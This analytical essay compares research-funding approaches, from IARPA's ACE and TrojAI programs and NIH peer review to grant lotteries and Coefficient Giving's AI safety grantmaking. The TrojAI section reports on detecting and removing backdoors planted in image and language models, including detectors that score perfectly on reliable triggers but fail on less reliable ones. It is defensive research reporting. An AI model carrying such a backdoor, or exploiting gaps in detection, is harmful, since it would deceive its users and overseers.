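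Testing on this scale took a lot of work. The testers built 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with trojans, according to the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). They made about 28,000 others that were either surplus or not accurate enough to use. ACE had not needed this work because its forecasts could be checked against real events.

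The first measure, the log score, worked badly because it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. A detector that is 99.9% sure of a trojan in a clean model gets a penalty of 6.9, while one that is 90% sure gets 2.3, though both made the same mistake. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to cap them, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans. The testers eventually changed the main measure to the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 1. One of the losing ACE teams had also recommended a measure of this type over the Brier score.

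Teams also fitted their detectors to the test. The testers ran detectors from three early image rounds on the models from the other two, and many that did well in their own round did poorly on the others. With each round, one team's entries did better on models from other rounds. The testers kept a third set of models in reserve in case teams were learning the answers through repeated submissions, and early results showed no sign of that. After passing a round's target, teams tended to try more experimental methods that scored worse. Unlike a race for first place, a fixed target leaves teams free to explore once they have passed it.

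### What the TrojAI scores left out

By 2024, TrojAI had expanded to large language models, and the top four teams' detectors all scored a perfect 1.0 on that round's test. The test had only 12 models, and the testers included a trojaned model only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

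A funder looking only at the official score would have thought the problem solved. The testers had set a high bar for a sound reason: a trojan that rarely works is hard to tell from an ordinary error. But a real attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time, and when the testers went back and checked their own test, they found that the rule had left out the cases that were hardest to detect. Twenty-four models are too few to estimate the drop precisely, but enough to show that the perfect score overstated how well trojans could be detected.

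Removing trojans proved harder than finding them. The testers scored each removal method by multiplying the share of the attack it removed by the share of the model's normal ability that survived. The best method for image models scored at least 0.94. On one published version of the leaderboard for language models, the best score was 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They also found that clean models often have natural weaknesses that look like trojans, which caused false alarms throughout the program.

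They conclude that TrojAI met its core objectives, but they also describe large language models as a security crisis for which the usual detection methods are obsolete. These can both be true, because in 2019 IARPA wrote the first targets for small image classifiers. Reese, the last program manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that the teams and testers had produced more than 150 publications, and that outside researchers were using the test models as a standard.

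### What a measured target does to research

Measured targets make it easier to stop a project and defend the decision. The five ACE teams answered the same questions on the same days, and an independent evaluator scored them all. A team that lost its funding could object to the questions, but it could hardly attribute the decision to the program manager's personal preferences. A funder can also use scores like these to answer critics, which the US Energy Department found difficult when it cancelled hundreds of awards in 2025.

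To cut teams this way, the funder has to choose a problem it can score. AI Impacts reports that ACE's questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, and that IARPA picked ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Such questions produce useful scores quickly, but intelligence agencies also need forecasts of rare disasters and of the world in ten years, which a yearly tournament can't score. Even the "contingent" questions in the program's name ("if this happens, what follows?") are hard to score, because nobody can check the answer unless the first event happens.

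IARPA paid for low Brier scores as a substitute for better intelligence in ACE, and for correct guesses about planted trojans as a substitute for safe AI models in TrojAI. ACE's measure was closer to its goal, because the questions were real and nobody knew the answers in advance. In TrojAI the testers planted every trojan, so a good score shows only that a detector can find the kinds of trojan the testers thought of.

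A target can also be too easy or too hard. The Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in the first year, so IARPA could no longer use the later targets to judge whether more money for that team was worthwhile. Comparing the project with other teams was still informative, but IARPA then dropped those teams, which left only control groups for comparison.

### Five programs under faster contracts

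IARPA (2026) announced five new AI programs on 29 April under its Emerging Technology Accelerator. According to Smith (2026), one would help engineers design electrical circuits, and another would combine commercial satellite data with public location data to answer intelligence questions. The others would interpret slang and coded language, work out from sound and images where someone filmed a video, and use video to assess neurological conditions remotely.

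IARPA is funding these programs through prototype "other transaction" agreements, which government agencies can use instead of ordinary contracts. Smith reports that the aim is to make awards faster and attract companies that don't usually work for the government. A project qualifies if a non-profit research institution or a company new to defence work plays a significant part, if all significant non-government participants are small businesses or such newcomers, or if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. ACE had no such conditions. Any US organisation except government laboratories and similar bodies could lead a team, and IARPA did not require cost sharing.

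The new conditions affect who can apply more than which teams get cut. A large defence contractor will probably need a smaller partner or its own money, while a university team like the Good Judgment Project could still qualify. The emphasis has also moved towards tools that the agencies can use soon, which favours teams with a working product over teams with an untested idea.

Neither IARPA's announcement nor Smith's article mentions yearly targets or outside testing, though the detailed calls may set both. The agreements are meant to let teams build a prototype, try it out and revise it, and a manager who works that way will want to revise the targets too. IARPA could still test most of these tools independently, for example by running the video program on clips whose location it already knows. Without such tests, the agency will find it harder to show why it kept one team and dropped another.

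## Can anyone forecast which research will succeed?

The forecasters in IARPA's tournament proved their skill on questions that mostly closed within a year, but it can take ten years to learn whether a research grant was worthwhile. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge, and even for precise ones it could be hard to find out what had happened.

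The evidence on forecasting research therefore comes from outcomes that could be checked sooner, such as citations, repeat experiments, grantees' milestones and AI test scores, which are all proxies for what a funder wants.

### What reviewers' scores predict

NIH has the largest record. A panel of scientists scores each application, and NIH converts the score into a percentile, where lower is better. It then funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out.

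Two studies of the grants NIH made between 1980 and 2008 seem to disagree about how well peer review scores predict a grant's productivity. The earlier one covered more than 130,000 grants and found that a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar track records and institutions. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was paired with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% earned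 no citations.

Both teams can be right. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants averaged about 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point worse they scored, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more than grants at the 15th. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574 in the earlier analysis, so a 96-citation difference is little help in choosing between two grants. With a hundred grants at each score, the better-scored group would have more citations in total nearly nine times out of ten. A large agency can therefore gain from scores that barely help with any single decision, while a foundation that makes thirty grants a year gains much less.

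Some of the gap of 96 may not reflect reviewers' skill. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH was becoming stricter, so newer grants would have had both better scores and more citations anyway. The earlier analysis avoided this by comparing grants from the same panel and year, and still found a link.

Reviewers were best at identifying the very best work. In the earlier analysis, a score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, compared with 7% fewer papers overall. Fang and colleagues also found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, while among grants with worse scores, those with neighbouring scores were indistinguishable. Reviewers seem able to recognise an exceptional proposal but not to rank the merely good ones. Both analyses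 cover only funded grants, so they can't show how many exceptional proposals the panels turned down.

A funder can get some of this information from applicants' track records, without a panel. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, found in large-scale publication data that scientists' past performance imperfectly predicts their later productivity and impact. This won't help much with newcomers, who have little past performance to judge.

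Reviewers may also mark down the most original ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who didn't know whose proposals they were scoring. Researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant evaluators. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, its rank would have moved by about 32 places on average.

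The most novel fifth of proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount, although a modest degree of novelty raised scores. This finding is less secure than the one about speciality, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty. They also didn't track the projects' outcomes, and they accept that very novel ideas may be worse on average. Still, funders should be careful about comparing scores across fields, since specialists tend to score proposals lower than generalists do.

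### Which findings will hold up

A finished study should be easier to judge than a proposal because forecasters can read its results. DARPA's SCORE program tested how well people and machines could predict whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would *replicate*, or hold up when researchers repeated the study with new data. The program involved 865 researchers and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

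Researchers have often used prediction markets to forecast whether findings will replicate, reading a price of 70 cents on a $1 contract as a 70% chance of replication. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares the final prices of such markets with a statistical measure called predictive power. Both predicted replication well, but the market prices were too high. The traders were academics who knew the field and could profit by being right, yet they expected more findings to replicate than did. A grantmaker who relies on conversations with researchers should probably expect at least as much optimism from them.

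Automated systems have done worse at this task. Some of SCORE's systems analysed features of a paper, and others ran artificial prediction markets. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems' predictions agreed modestly with human experts' opinions but couldn't distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times (2026) that the AI predictions were "still not that impressive".

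However, SCORE's systems are a poor guide to what current AI models can do. The Center for Open Science has since run a public contest in which teams could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method. In the first round, ten teams predicted 132 replications, and none beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In the second round, 15 teams predicted 130 replications, and every team's best model beat 0.25. That is fast progress, though the results overstate the models' skill if the organisers chose each team's best model after seeing the scores. The third round had only 41 usable replications, so luck could have decided much of the ranking.

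None of these contests tested the AI systems and the human markets on the same claims, so they don't show which is better at judging research. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, runs a more direct comparison called ForecastBench, which scores language models against the public and superforecasters, but its questions aren't about which grants will pay off. A funder could cheaply test whether models can predict that by having a model and its grantmakers answer the same questions about each new grant, then comparing their scores after two years. It should use new grants because the model's training data may include the outcomes of old ones.

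### What funders predicted about their own grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long invited its grantmakers to include predictions in their grant proposals. They might give a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date, or an 80% chance that the foundation will want to renew the grant. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 predictions across all the foundation's causes, of which grantmakers had marked 743 true or false.

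The Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than guessing. Forecasters can do badly in two ways. They can be badly *calibrated*, which means that the things they call 70% likely don't happen 70% of the time. Or they can have poor *resolution*, which means that they don't separate what will happen from what won't. When about half of all predictions come true, as they did here, the score is approximately

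Brier score = 0.25 + calibration error − resolution

Prieto puts the resolution at 0.037, compared with 0.25 for a perfect forecaster. The calibration error must then be only about 0.004. So the grantmakers knew fairly well how unsure they were, but they were not much good at telling the grants apart. They did about as well as someone who could sort the predictions into two equal groups, with 69% coming true in one and 31% in the other.

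The grantmakers were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Predictions they rated above 90% likely came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of these. Their long-range predictions were as accurate as their short-range ones, perhaps because they avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to forecast.

The true record may be worse than this, because grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, and nearly half of those that had come due were still unscored. But they typically spent only seconds or minutes on each prediction. Prieto suspects that better resolution would take much more time, and doubts that the time would be worth it. That view seems reasonable for small grants at a funder short of staff, but it is harder to defend for a $20 million grant.

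*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly funds global health. Of 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had results. Staff were slightly too pessimistic about events they thought unlikely and slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely. For example, events they put at 17% on average happened 25% of the time. They also found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. If most projects run late, a missed date is weak evidence that a particular project is failing. A funder that stops projects over missed dates should first check how late its successful projects were.

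These records mostly measure whether grantees did what they planned. A team could hire and publish on time, win a renewal and count as a success on every prediction, even if its research mattered to no one.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The value of an alignment grant depends partly on how fast AI improves, so a safety funder would like to know who can forecast AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI test scores, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

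| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. That is some reason to prefer experts on this subject, but the four outcomes had a common cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

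Neither group's typical member beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. A funder can therefore start with the current trend for free and pay forecasters to predict when it will change.

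The forecasters also disagreed about long-term dangers, including the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between their short-run accuracy and their views on risk by 2100 were all close to zero. On this evidence, a funder can't settle a dispute about AI risk by asking whichever side has the better forecasting record. The next batch of questions closes in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

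### Asking what the grant would change

A funder can't decide whether to pay for a project just from a forecast that it will succeed, because it might succeed with someone else's money. The funder can ask for two *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that apply only if some other event happens. Both would estimate the project's chance of success, one if the funder pays for it and one if the funder doesn't.

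Suppose a team wants $600,000 to develop a method for finding hidden faults in language models. The funder chooses an outcome that anyone can check, which is that by the end of 2029 two AI companies will have reported using the method before releasing a model. It then asks ten forecasters two questions:

- If we make this grant, how likely is that outcome?
- If we don't, how likely is it?

The median forecasts are a 30% chance of success with the grant and 26% without it. The gap is small because the team is well known and another funder would probably step in. If the funder values the outcome at $10 million, the grant is worth 0.04 × $10 million = $400,000, which is less than it costs, so the funder should refuse.

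A second team requests the same sum for a more unusual method, and forecasters put its chance of success at 12% with the grant and 1% without it. The grant adds 11 percentage points, which gives it an expected value of $1.1 million, so the funder should make it. Reviewers who were asked only which project was more likely to succeed would have chosen the first team's.

Gaps of 4 or 11 points between conditional forecasts are about as large as the errors in funders' own forecasts. Some of those errors will cancel, since a forecaster who overrates fault-finding in general will overrate it in both answers. But forecasters may also think that a funder who makes the grant must have learned something good about the team, and so give a higher answer to the first question even if they think the money would make no difference.

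A funder can remove that problem by deciding some grants by lottery and telling the forecasters so. The lottery result doesn't depend on the team's quality, so any difference between the two answers must reflect the effect forecasters expect the money to have. As with IARPA's contingent questions, only one of the two answers for each grant can be checked, so the funder has to judge its forecasters over many grants.

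An outcome in 2029 comes too late to help with a renewal in 2027, so the funder also needs an early sign. Suppose the milestone it is considering for the first team is that an outside laboratory gets the method working within a year. Forecasters give this a 40% chance. They put the 2029 outcome at 60% if the laboratory succeeds and 10% if it fails, which averages to the original 30%. The milestone is useful because the result would change how much the funder wants to continue. If the two forecasts were 32% and 28% instead, the milestone would be nearly useless, and the funder would know that before writing it into a contract.

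The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 project *Conditional Trees* looked for the most informative questions of this kind, using AI risk as its case study. But any estimate of the link between the early sign and the later outcome is itself a long-range forecast, and the tournament results suggest that a good short-term record doesn't show whose estimate to trust.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

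If reviewers can spot the bad proposals and a few outstanding ones but can't rank the rest, a funder could choose among the rest at random. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications, and that NIH then fund within that group by lottery or according to its priorities. The grantmaking.ai round had 91 endorsed proposals and money for 33, which is the sort of situation their suggestion addresses.

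The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tried a lottery from 2017 in a program called Experiment!, which gave up to €120,000 for risky ideas. Knoke describes the procedure in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. Staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120, and a jury that didn't know the applicants' names chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every fundable proposal into a drum, including the jury's choices, and drew the same number again.

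The same share of projects, 60%, led to publications whether the jury or the lottery picked them. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a report of a talk by the foundation's program director, says that patents and later careers were also similar. But Experiment! funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery, and reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 projects in each group. The result rules out a very large difference, but the jury's picks could still have been noticeably better. Counting publications would also miss the one project in a hundred that the program was meant to find.

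A larger trial would be difficult. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines one in which a British health research programme would fund some proposals by lottery and others by committee, then compare the benefit to patients. But the programme typically receives only several hundred applications a year, and many would not be good enough to enter the lottery.

The Austrian Science Fund has run a similar lottery, 1000 Ideas, since 2019, with grants of €50,000 to €175,000. Vingre, who took part in an evaluation, reports in *Funding high-risk research* that applicants' past citations mattered less to who won than in the fund's ordinary grants, and that interdisciplinary and novel work did better. The funded projects' citations also varied more widely. About a quarter of grantees said they had missed their original aims, but most still found something to publish. A funder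 hoping for a few large successes should want this wider spread, but it can't be credited to the lottery alone, because the programme also hides applicants' names, asks for risky ideas and tells people in advance that failure is acceptable.

Lotteries also allow a fair comparison between funded and unfunded researchers, which ARPA-E's records do not. New Zealand's Health Research Council has funded shortlisted applicants at random since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the plausible range ran from 33% fewer to 39% more, and Barnett and colleagues call the result inconclusive. But a funder that used this design for ten years would learn more about the value of its grants than it could from reviewers' scores.

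Lotteries are less certain to save time. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022, and applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Each proposal is easier to review because reviewers only check whether it is good enough, but they have far more to read. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028 because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

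A German foundation that supports new ideas in higher education avoided that problem by holding the lottery before the review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 round. Applicants submitted 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 and invited full proposals for them, and reviewers chose 152 to fund. Based on reported hours, the process cost about €4.2 million in applicants' and reviewers' time, compared with an estimated €13.1 million if everyone confident enough to write a full proposal had done so. Applicants were almost evenly split on whether they preferred it to ordinary review.

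That saving makes sense when there are many ideas of similar value. If one proposal is worth more than all the others together, it has about one chance in twelve of reaching a reviewer under this method.

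## How does the largest AI safety funder choose its grants?

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving investigates a possible grant and then has to convince a colleague or two. The foundation doesn't use numerical targets like IARPA's, panel scores or a lottery. Most of the reasoning behind this approach dates from 2016, when the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy. When it changed its name, it said it wanted to help more donors, but its mission stayed the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

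### Why it accepts failure

In 2016 the foundation announced that it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success was large enough. For example, it would consider two $1 million grants equally good if one was certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none. It suspected that the best giving would look more like the second grant, because a few past successes were so large. Its main example was the Rockefeller Foundation's work on crop yields, which led to the Green Revolution. The announcement cited an estimate that this work had saved over a billion people from starvation.

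Under this approach, called hits-based giving, the foundation decided to reject any principle that would have ruled out the largest past successes. It would therefore not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to be able to justify every grant in writing.

However, a principle that would have blocked the Green Revolution might also have blocked many bad projects that nobody remembers. The foundation conceded that it would often look overconfident and poorly informed, and that it sometimes would be. It hoped to protect itself by hiring people who knew their fields very well. It warned that a funder without such knowledge drifts towards projects that others have turned down for good reasons. This is another example of the optimiser's curse, because the funder who rates a project most highly has missed the evidence in other funders' refusals that its estimate is too high.

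### Dividing the money between worldviews

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who ran the foundation for years, explains that it doesn't simply rank all its options because many comparisons depend on questions nobody can settle. For example, some people think a chicken's suffering counts for almost nothing next to a person's, while others would count it at 1–10% or more.

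In 2018 Open Philanthropy said it would probably divide its capital into buckets, each run according to a different worldview. A funder that compared everything on one scale would send its whole budget to one cause because of a single number. For example, suppose a dollar could either help one person or spare 50 hens a similar amount of suffering. Helping the person does twice as much good if a hen counts for 1% of a person, but helping the hens does five times as much good if a hen counts for 10%.

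According to *Worldview Diversification*, the foundation aims to be neutral about risk, because doing no good doesn't bankrupt a charity. So, unlike an investor, it didn't diversify to make its returns steadier. Strictly, a risk-neutral funder shouldn't split the money in the hen example. If it thought 1% and 10% equally likely, it would count a hen at 5.5%, and spending the money on hens would look almost three times as good as the alternative. Splitting makes sense if each bucket's first dollars do much more good than its last, or if averaging two moral views is the wrong way to handle a disagreement between them.

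The buckets still affect where the money goes. The foundation has committed $4.5 billion over three years to GiveWell's global health recommendations (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). It made the additional commitments while one of its AI teams was planning for AI to transform society within the same few years.

### The test for a cause and the bar for a grant

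The foundation chooses causes by three criteria: *importance* (how much good it would do to solve the problem), *neglectedness* (how little others are spending on it) and *tractability* (how far extra money would help). Neglectedness can outweigh the other two. An extra $1 million adds 10% to a field that receives $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to one that receives $1 billion, so if the fields are equally important and tractable, the money does a hundred times more good in the smaller one. Donors give AI safety far more than they did in 2017, which makes it a much weaker candidate by this criterion. The case for it now depends more on importance and tractability, and the foundation believes both have risen.

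In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought the test too unwieldy to apply to individual grants, and relied on the judgement of staff who knew the field. Junior grantmakers on its technical AI safety team now use the same three headings to write up projects that don't exist yet, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a placement notice from MATS, a training program for safety researchers.

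A grant must also clear a bar, which is the good per dollar that the foundation expects from keeping the money for later. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it had based its 2015 bar partly on a yearly budget of 5% of its available capital. In global health the bar is a number, which the foundation lowered this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, according to the blog post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). The benchmark is roughly the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so a $1 million grant has to do as much good as giving $1 billion to people with that income. AI grantmakers also speak of a bar, but theirs is a matter of judgement.

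### From first contact to payment

In 2016 every grant needed the approval of both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy wanted few decision-makers because a case has to be simple if many people must understand it. In 2017 it added the 50/40/10 rule for its program officers, the grantmakers in charge of an area. At least half of an officer's money had to go to grants that Karnofsky and Tuna understood and supported. Up to 40% could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that met neither condition, after some basic checks, so an officer could champion a project without having to persuade anyone.

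Coefficient Giving now makes grants in five stages, described in *Grantmaking Process*. A grantmaker first talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues, so that nobody spends weeks on an idea those colleagues would never approve. Grantmakers often skip this step for renewals of similar size and for people who applied through an open call.

The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The grantmaker asks what could go wrong. They also ask what the team would do with grants of different sizes, to estimate the *marginal value* of the money, meaning the good an additional dollar would do. The grantmaker then writes up the case for approval, which usually takes another week or two. Approval is effectively the final decision, since more than 99.5% of approved grants are eventually paid. Legal checks and payment took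 a median of 22 days for American non-profits in 2024, and 76 days for universities abroad.

In an earlier version of its procedure, Open Philanthropy estimated that a grant would take 2–10 hours of the grantee's time, and that the largest grants would take six to nine months or more to complete. It has since cut the estimate for the longest grants to four to six months. The most complicated grants have become quicker, but an ordinary grantee seems to spend more time on the process than before. Both versions cover all the foundation's causes, so AI grants may be faster than either estimate.

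After payment, the grantmaker checks in by phone or with a form about every six months. The foundation asks for written reports only when the law requires them. Grantmakers can make later payments depend on milestones, but the standard procedure has nothing like ARPA-E's quarterly ratings.

### Bigger grants and new organisations

Granted AI reported that the foundation might spend much more than the $40 million it had set aside for its 2025 call for technical safety research, if it received enough good applications. Since then the AI teams have moved towards *active grantmaking*, in which a grantmaker studies the field, decides what it lacks, outlines an organisation to provide it, recruits a founder and helps with the launch. The governance team closed its open call in 2026 partly to free staff for this work. It named the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies as one of the gaps.

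Active grantmaking makes the foundation more like DARPA, where program managers also start with a goal and look for teams to pursue it. But DARPA often pays rival teams to pursue the same goal, and the manager learns something when one of them fails. A foundation that recruits a single founder for its own idea loses that check, and the founder has little reason to tell it that the idea was poor.

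The grants have also grown. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for AI safety, biosecurity and other global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Redwood Research will receive over $70 million in two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will get $68 million over three years, at least 2.7 times as much per year as over the previous four. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, raised $50 million for two years, after doubling its staff in six months.

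The fastest large grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who wants to start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The foundation approved an initial $10 million grant 12 days after first speaking with him.

The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Resolution has chosen a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets in the hope that a single success would justify more confidence in alignment. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions concern Resolution's ability to use the money rather than its research results, so they are not milestones of the kind DARPA or IARPA would set. That may be sensible for theoretical work, where an early result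 might mean little, but it leaves Coefficient Giving without an agreed reason to stop funding the work.

### How it stops

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants end unless they are renewed, and each renewal needs a new investigation. A grantmaker there can therefore stop funding a project more easily, and with less need to explain why, than an ARPA-E director, who has to act to end a project early.

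Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team has the clearest published rules. A group that wants a renewal must list its main achievements with evidence, set goals for the next two years, and submit at least one budget no larger than its current one. The team also makes a few "experimental" grants, which are capped at $300,000 and can't be renewed. These grantees know from the start when the money will end, so the team doesn't have to tell them later that it is ending their funding.

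The foundation has also left whole areas. In 2021 it turned its criminal justice program into an independent organisation, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million to start with. It said it expected to do more good per dollar in global health, so the decision was about the cause rather than the grantees' performance. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, withdrew from several smaller areas, including the welfare of wild animals and of possible digital minds. Moskovitz explained that such grants use up attention and reputation as well as money. A group in one of those areas could lose its funding even if its work was good.

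The reasons for individual decisions are much harder to find. Since 2017 the foundation has listed basic facts about most grants in a database, but it has written in detail about only some of them. When it doesn't renew a grant, the database just lists no further grant, so outsiders can't tell whether the team disappointed its grantmaker, closed, or found another donor.

### The OpenAI grant

The foundation's most criticised AI grant is the $30 million over three years that it recommended in 2017 for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its published explanation, the foundation justified the grant mainly by the influence it expected from the partnership, and less by what the money would fund.

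OpenAI later became one of the companies whose race to build powerful AI worries the foundation most. Critics say the grant lent OpenAI credibility among people concerned about safety. In a 2026 public discussion of grantmaking, a commenter called the grant a bad one in hindsight and asked the foundation to explain, before hiring more grantmakers, what had gone wrong. The money probably mattered little, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It is hard to measure what the endorsement was worth or what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

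The grant also involved personal ties, which the foundation disclosed at the time. Two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. In 2016 the foundation openly accepted such risks, arguing that excluding friends would exclude some of the best ideas. Coefficient Giving now requires grantmakers to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict. But Open Philanthropy had already stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds, so a reader would not learn of similar ties today.

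### Is the limit time or money?

In spring 2026, Muehlhauser explained to possible applicants why staff time limits the foundation more than money does. If it hired one fewer AI grantmaker, he said, the $30 million or more that this person would have directed to grants in the first year would usually sit in an account for another year. A former grantmaker there roughly estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time.

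A commenter who has worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't believe it. He named five organisations, including the evaluator METR and the training program MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires such evaluators for a month or two, and they give millions to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the smaller fund is doing harm.

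Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of donors, and money from others is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- It only recently became able to use more, and the foundation can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for an investigation that nobody has time to do.

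Only the last two support the claim that time is the limit. An organisation that wants other donors would gain nothing from more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, and one below the bar is short of money because the foundation has a better use for it. Muehlhauser also said that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more work per dollar than answering applications. This answers the commenter's dilemma fairly well, since giving more to a known organisation may be easy while starting a new one is hard, and the smaller fund may be useful because the larger one has a queue. It also suggests a cheaper remedy than hiring, which another participant proposed. The foundation could tell other funders which organisations are in its queue and which have fallen below its bar.

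The $30 million figure also overstates what a new grantmaker adds. If the money would otherwise be granted a year later, the grantmaker adds only the value that would be lost by waiting. If grants lose a fifth of their value with each year of delay, that is $6 million. This is still many times a grantmaker's salary, and the estimate would be higher for someone who thinks transformative AI is only two years away.

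Some of the shortage comes from the foundation's own standards. Muehlhauser said it hires people straight from university for some roles but needs experienced managers to supervise them, and that it often hires fewer people than it planned. Lower standards would bring in more grantmakers, but each would decide on tens of millions of dollars.

### What shorter investigations cost

Whether the foundation should investigate less depends on which side of that dispute is right. Suppose half of all proposals are good. Every project costs 1, and good projects return 3 while poor ones return nothing. All good projects pass both careful and quick investigations, but a fifth of poor projects also pass a careful investigation and half pass a quick one. A careful investigation takes twice as long as a quick one.

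Suppose each good project gains 2 points and each poor one loses 1. A grantmaker who investigates ten proposals carefully funds five good projects and one poor one, for a net gain of 9. In the same time, they could investigate twenty proposals quickly and fund ten good projects and five poor ones, for a net gain of 15. But if there is only enough money for six grants, the quick method funds four good projects and two poor ones, for a net gain of 6, while the careful method still gains 9. So a funder should investigate quickly if it is short of time and carefully if it is short of money.

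The example assumes that a poor grant wastes only the money spent on it. If each poor grant also does damage that brings the total loss to 3, the careful method wins again, by 7 to 5, even when money is plentiful. Critics think the OpenAI grant was this kind of mistake. A grant that endorses an AI company, or builds up one organisation as the main authority on a safety question, could do such damage, while a grant to study how a network stores facts is unlikely to.

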